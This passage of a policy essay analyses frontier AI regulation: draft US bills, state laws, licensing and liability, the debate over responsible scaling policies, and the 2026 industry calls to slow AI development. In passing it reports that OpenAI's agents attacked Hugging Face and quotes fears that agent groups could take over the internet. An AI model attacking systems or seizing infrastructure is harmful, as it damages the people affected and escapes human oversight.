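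| Stopping a dangerous model | The Secretary of Commerce issues an order, and the company can appeal | The Commerce Department has to persuade a federal court |
| Updating the standards | The Commerce Department can issue rules | Congress has to pass a new law |
| State laws | Overrides state rules on frontier safety | Does the same, and stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

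Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The court would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

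Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved. The Commerce Department suspended one of its models in June, and a government that can stop a model for safety reasons can also do so to punish a company it dislikes. An independent court is a sensible protection against that, but this doesn't justify telling the court about only one side of the tradeoff or letting evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators under such a system to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

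Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also said the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants in law, partly because Amodei's ideas about slowing development were so new. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Anthropic had chosen to offer this text as a starting point for negotiation. That criticism is fair, since bills usually get weaker as legislators bargain over them.

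Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Transformer's analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

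### The case against relying on law

Legislation is slow. New York's legislature passed the first RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect about 18 months later. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows 27-fold in those 18 months. The FRONTIER Act would give companies a year after enactment to publish their frameworks.

Legislators can partly solve this by letting an agency update the details. SB 53 only has a state department recommend new definitions each year, and the legislature may ignore them. The FRONTIER Act lets an official revise the requirements for frameworks, but oddly, the official may raise but not lower the computing threshold that determines which models the law covers. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations to train with a third as many a year later. A new company could then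 build a dangerous model that the law doesn't cover.

Governments also lack people who understand frontier models. Licensed verifiers would help only if enough qualified ones exist, and they are already scarce. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and lets the government revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved prove unsafe. But developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, which tends to produce lenient auditors. New York's method of charging developers for the regulator's costs could fund government experts or verifiers assigned by the government.

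Companies also complain about the burden. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the bill's "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for data. This concern is serious for small companies, but the laws mostly exempt them. The strictest duties in the FRONTIER Act apply only to developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. An audit would cost a company of that size far less than a delay would.

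### Licensing, liability and treaties

Under a licensing system, a company would need permission before it trained, used or released a model above a certain level. Governments already license nuclear reactors and new medicines this way. The company would have to show that its model was safe, so uncertainty would count against release. That would restore the burden of proof that Anthropic has dropped for automated research, and someone outside the company would make the decision.

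Licensing also does the most harm if the regulator is wrong. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a highly capable model has no harmful goals, so a regulator might approve nothing or everything, depending on how strict it is. A licence required only for release would not address the dangers of internal use. At first, licensing would work best for things a regulator can inspect, such as protection against theft or the isolation of test environments.

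Liability avoids some of these problems, because a court does not have to define safety in advance. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. Neither state law makes much use of liability. Unlike SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, SB 53 creates no liability for harm that others do with a model (Latham & Watkins, 2025). The RAISE Act does not let private citizens sue under it.

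A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that does more damage than the company is worth. If an attack killed a million people and courts valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public, so its owners would bear at most 15% of the loss. The owners would have too little reason to prevent the attack, even if victims could prove what had caused it.

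The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents, to make up for catastrophes too large to compensate. Courts could apply such a rule to warning incidents like the Hugging Face attack. Governments could also require insurance, as the United States does for nuclear power, where reactor owners contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Insurers would then have their own money at stake when judging a developer's safeguards, though they would have little past data to set premiums.

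American and European laws can reach foreign companies that sell in those markets, but none of these measures stops a foreign developer that stays out of them. Altman called in September for federal regulation and for government help in arranging a treaty with China to slow AI development. Such a treaty would need ways to check that both sides were complying. Large data centres are hard to hide, which helps, but the improvements in algorithms that weaken a computing threshold would also make secret training easier over time. National laws are useful in the meantime because the companies closest to automating AI research are American.

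### What each kind of law does to the argument from competition

The argument that competition will defeat a voluntary promise depends on four premises, and the laws differ in which of them they remove.

| | Keeping the promise costs most when it matters most | Rivals are not bound | The company can rewrite the promise | Nobody outside can penalise a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy | Remains | Rivals need a policy, but it can be weak | Remains, though the company may have to explain changes | Removed only for failure to publish |
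| Follow the published policy | Remains | Rivals are bound only by their own texts | Remains | Removed, though US state fines are small |
| Meet a legal standard | Eased, because rivals bear similar costs | Removed where the law applies | Removed | Removed if the penalties are large |
| Obtain a licence | Eased in the same way | Removed where the law applies | Removed | Removed, since the government can refuse permission |
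| Pay for harm | Eased, because proceeding also becomes more expensive | Removed for companies that victims can sue | Removed, since liability does not depend on the promise | Removed up to what the company can pay |
| Obey a treaty | Eased among members | Removed among members | Removed, unless a government withdraws | Depends on the governments that joined |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave most of the central problem unsolved. They make it riskier for a company to break its promise secretly, but the company can still weaken that promise, and its rivals may never have made one. EU law solves more of the problem because the Commission can reject a company's own judgment of what risk is acceptable, but this applies only to companies that want to sell in Europe.

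The state laws might still help companies that would pause if they trusted their rivals to do the same. In the earlier two-company example, such a company needs to be 50% confident that its rival will pause. If one point in that example is worth $567 million, a $1 million fine lowers that threshold only to 49.9%. Reliable information about rivals could help far more than such a fine. But California keeps companies' summaries of internal risks confidential, so a company cannot use them to learn whether a rival is racing to automate research.

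## Whether the policies help or delay stronger measures

California and New York now require companies to have safety policies but still let the companies write them. People who promoted the policies can call this a success, since a voluntary promise became law within three years. Critics suspect that legislators would have demanded more if companies had not already offered something that looked adequate.

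If the critics are right, a policy can do harm even when the company keeps every promise in it, because it makes further scaling look responsible, puts the burden on those who want to stop scaling to prove the policy inadequate, and gives governments a reason to wait.

### What the critics feared in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major developer did. When Anthropic published its policy that September, many supporters of a pause saw it as a rival proposal, because it let development continue unless a test gave a reason to stop.

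Wasil did not object to companies making voluntary commitments, but feared that governments would treat them as a reason not to intervene. The heads of these companies expected their systems to enable large-scale biological attacks within two or three years. He pointed out that society does not let technology executives run nuclear facilities on their own terms. He wanted a global limit on the computing power used for AI, a licensing agency with emergency powers, or an international body like the one that inspects nuclear programmes.

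Campaigners for a complete halt complained that the policies had already changed the debate. They said Amodei was using Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. METR had described its proposal as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing, which put the campaigners at one end and the companies' preferred option in the centre.

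Campos objected to the name "responsible scaling policy". Several experts had told him that models at Anthropic's Level 3 carried about a 1% risk of catastrophe, and he thought the honest term for accepting that risk was "catastrophic scaling". Paul Christiano, who had developed much of the idea, agreed that people could reasonably refuse to call a 1% risk of extinction responsible, and he doubted that the name was right.

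The complaint about the burden of proof is partly correct. Anthropic's 2025 policy did require the company to show that a model was safely below a threshold. But once it had shown this, it could keep scaling without anyone's permission, whereas under a licence or a moratorium it would have to justify continuing to scale at all.

### Three defences

Christiano did not think voluntary policies could replace regulation. He expected some companies to refuse them and others to apply them without proper oversight, and he thought the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. In his view, a competent government would have regulated immediately. But he predicted that the policies would make good regulation more likely, because officials could see what companies already did and strict precautions would start to look normal. He said he would have had significant reservations about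 the policies if he had expected them to make good regulation less likely.

He also thought that a lasting global pause, enforced and extended to chip production, would reduce risk further. He was less sure that a pause on large training runs in the West alone would be good, because chips would pile up during it, letting companies catch up quickly once it ended, and some development would move to countries with laxer rules. One reader replied that companies order so many chips because they are scaling, so a pause would also shrink the stockpile.

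Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, called responsible scaling policies "pauses done right". A good policy specifies, at least for one company, who must stop, what would let them start again, and who decides, all of which a general call to pause leaves open. Hubinger also worried that a badly designed pause would drive companies abroad and end their cooperation with regulators, who depended on them for access to models.

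Karnofsky, who had not yet joined Anthropic, wrote that the world would pause at once if it were up to him. But it was not, and he called the policies a "robustly good compromise" with people who had other views. Campos replied that they were a compromise only with people more optimistic than Karnofsky and ignored everyone more worried. Karnofsky answered that, as things stood, reaching agreement with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress.

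### How much delay would cancel the benefit

Christiano guessed that a very good policy, properly implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. Whether a policy is worth having despite some delay to regulation depends heavily on that figure. To use invented numbers, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if nobody acts and 0.5% under a strong law, and that a strong law has a 50% chance of passing if companies have no policies.

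| Voluntary policies | Chance of a strong law | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.25% |
| Very good, cutting the risk from 10% to 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Weak, cutting the risk from 10% to 8% | 60% | 3.5% |
| Weak | 50% | 4.25% |
| Weak | 30% | 5.75% |

A policy as good as Christiano hoped for would be worth having even if it permanently ruled out a strong law, but a weak policy does harm once it lowers the chance of a strong law below about 37%. Critics and defenders were often discussing different documents, as Campos complained at the time. METR described an ambitious ideal, while companies adopted less demanding policies under the same name. Christiano's ideal also included a commitment to pause when safeguards were not ready, which the leading companies have since weakened or dropped.

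### How the predictions turned out

| Who | Expectation in 2023 | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Policies make effective regulation more likely | Several laws build on them, but the main US ones set no minimum level of safety |
| Hubinger | Policies work as a pause with clear conditions | Anthropic removed the conditions before they ever stopped it |
| Karnofsky | Companies improve a first version faster than an industry can agree on standards | Companies revised often, but loosened their promises to pause |
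| Campos | Standards rise slowly, and perhaps only after accidents | The strongest calls for restraint followed accidents |
| Wasil | Companies abandon their policies under competition | Anthropic rewrote its policy, largely for that reason |
| Campaigners for a halt | Policies keep a halt outside respectable debate | Slowing down became respectable, but most company leaders still reject a halt |

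California is the strongest evidence for Christiano's prediction. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written the kind of document its law requires, so legislators did not have to invent the concepts, and companies could not easily claim that compliance was impossible. But a law modelled on what companies already do may require nothing more, and Christiano wanted the public to demand more than companies would volunteer.

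The European example supports his argument less than it seems to. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and negotiators agreed on its main terms in December 2023, less than three months after Anthropic published the first policy. The policies therefore cannot explain why Europe has a law, though they supplied much of the structure of the code of practice that followed. Shortly before the December agreement, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The proposal failed, but it shows that self-regulation appealed to these governments as an alternative to binding rules.

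Britain fits the critics' account better. On 26 October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government would not rush to regulate AI. The next day it published the safety policies it had requested from leading companies. Sunak's stated reason for waiting was that nobody understood the technology well enough to write sensible laws, so he might have waited even without the policies. But they did let him show some action on safety in the meantime.

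In 2025, within the two to three years Wasil had mentioned, companies began to say they could not rule out that their models would help with biological weapons. The EU's duties for new models began that August, and California's took effect the following January. Binding rules therefore arrived at about the same time as the risk, though Congress had passed none.

### The fight over SB 1047

The critics' main example of a company using its own policy to weaken a law is SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, undergo outside audits and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and it would have let the attorney general sue those that did not.

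In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support the bill only with amendments. It argued that safety practices were too new for the state to prescribe, and that companies should experiment with their own plans. Courts could then consider the quality of a company's plan if a catastrophe happened. Anthropic also wanted to remove a proposed regulator and most of the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Wiener accepted many of the changes. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites this episode as evidence that the company weakened governance efforts.

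Critics had predicted this, because Anthropic wanted the law to resemble its own policy and leave the details to companies. However, Anthropic then used the voluntary policies to argue for a binding rule. Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. He compared the bill's safety plans with those Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had, and argued that a law was needed because some companies had no such plan and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs.

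OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. In its public letter, OpenAI argued mainly that rules on national security should be federal and that the bill would drive talent out of California. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and could give the public a false sense of security. None of these arguments depended on companies having policies, so the veto is weak evidence that the policies caused delay. SB 53 took effect a year later than SB 1047 would have, and it did not include the earlier bill's audits or liability for harm.

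OpenAI provided a clearer example in August 2025, when it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Signing either one was voluntary. California did not grant the general exemption OpenAI wanted.

*Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, describes how OpenAI's position on regulation changed with its audience. Altman told Congress in 2023 that AI needed regulation. By 2025 OpenAI was warning that regulation would weaken America against China, and was pressing for federal law to override state rules. In spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed Washington, OpenAI endorsed legislation in Illinois, including a bill that ControlAI says would largely have shielded it from liability. A company with a safety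 policy can evidently lobby for or against regulation, so the policy is a poor guide to what the company will support.

### The history nobody can observe

Measuring the policies' effect on regulation would require comparing the real world with one in which companies never wrote them. No country can serve as that comparison, because the same few companies sell almost everywhere. Companies may also write policies because they expect regulation, as some did when the British government asked them to, so a link between policies and later laws would not show which caused the other.

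Without the policies, legislators in 2024 might have passed something like the original SB 1047, or they might equally have passed nothing because they had no agreed idea of a capability threshold. Christiano said he had mostly seen the policies proposed where the likely alternative was less action. That is plausible for 2023, but it is one participant's impression. Testimony from legislators about why they voted as they did on particular bills would be better evidence than a count of laws.

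The policies' effect on the terms of the debate is easier to judge. They made it normal for a company to admit that its products might become too dangerous to release. They also made "scale, but with safeguards" the default position, so that for nearly three years, until the summer of 2026, the leading companies mostly discussed how to proceed and seldom whether to.

### The industry asks to slow down

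In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their petition, "Pacing the Frontier", called for an international framework. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk starting one alone.

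Amodei adopted the petition's phrase on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been drastically speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that leaders of other large AI companies had backed the call within two days.

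His plan has three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise obstruct them.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic made its commitment only to the evaluators. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would publish without Anthropic's editorial control, though the terms announced in October let the company require narrow redactions.

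Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. "What would you do with the extra time?" he asks. He argues that the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, and compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but it is less convincing about security, tests and legislation, which all take years and could have begun without a more dangerous model.

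In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced Anthropic's 14-day wait and said the company had delayed the start of training from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

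The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this 14-day wait nearly worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He had understood the September essay as an offer to slow to 50, but now thinks the offer is closer to 85. If we are six model generations from losing control, and nothing advances during the waits, waiting 14 days for each generation would gain 84 days in total.

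Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. On Häggström's assumptions, six such waits would gain roughly 12 to 18 months, while Anthropic's own wait would gain less than three months in total. Amodei believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, so the legal requirement would just about provide enough time. The number of generations is a guess, and the real gain would be smaller in both cases because researchers would keep working with older models during each wait.

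Häggström wants Anthropic to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, which supporters abbreviate as SURA. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. The writer Scott Alexander argued against SURA in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, defended it in reply. The case for SURA depends largely on how governments would react. After Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute, so a dramatic announcement from a leading company can influence officials. But creating an institute would fall far short of imposing a rule that stops Anthropic's competitors.

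In his November essay, Amodei argues against stopping because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe development is possible. He adds, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." This promise to pause includes no threshold, test or outside judge, so it is much vaguer than the one Anthropic withdrew in February.

### The statement against Anthropic

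On 18 November, between Amodei's two essays, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which revives the 2023 complaint about legitimacy in a harsher form. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it weakened its pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". Its organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe company and, they say, uses that reputation for commercial and political ends.

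The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and three mathematicians who won the Fields Medal. Leaders of groups that want AI development paused signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said the members of this coalition "disagree on almost everything" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Their agreement about Anthropic is therefore little guide to what should replace its policy. Some signatories also have commercial interests at stake. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

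Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also signed. Tegmark calls Anthropic "the most guilty" of the companies pursuing self-improving AI, although his institute's index ranked it first for safety in July. Both can be true, because a company can have better safeguards than its competitors and still do more to hasten the danger. Aguirre wants Anthropic to stop its work on self-improving AI immediately and push for laws that make its competitors stop too.

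The record supports some of these charges better than others. Anthropic did tell investors that its business depends on using AI to build better AI, and it did drop its promise to pause. But the statement's charge that it weakened its pledges "quietly" is unfair as a description of the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and defended in public. The charge about lobbying is partly right. Anthropic sought a weaker SB 1047 and circulated a weak federal draft, but it also endorsed SB 53 and opposed the 2025 attempt to ban state regulation of AI.

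Amodei's essay of 30 November answers the main accusation indirectly. He writes that his "Race to the Top" does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does this but thinks its idea of "the top" is still woefully inadequate. If so, the race would not be worthwhile even if every competitor followed.

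On legislation, Amodei now takes a position closer to his critics'. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and he says that complying with it should not protect a company from liability. Anthropic's October draft bill would have stopped states from making their own rules on frontier safety. According to Mowshowitz, the company's head of federal affairs described that draft as a translation of ideas Anthropic had promoted for months. The essay is a real change from the draft, but the next text Anthropic gives legislators will be better evidence of its position than either.
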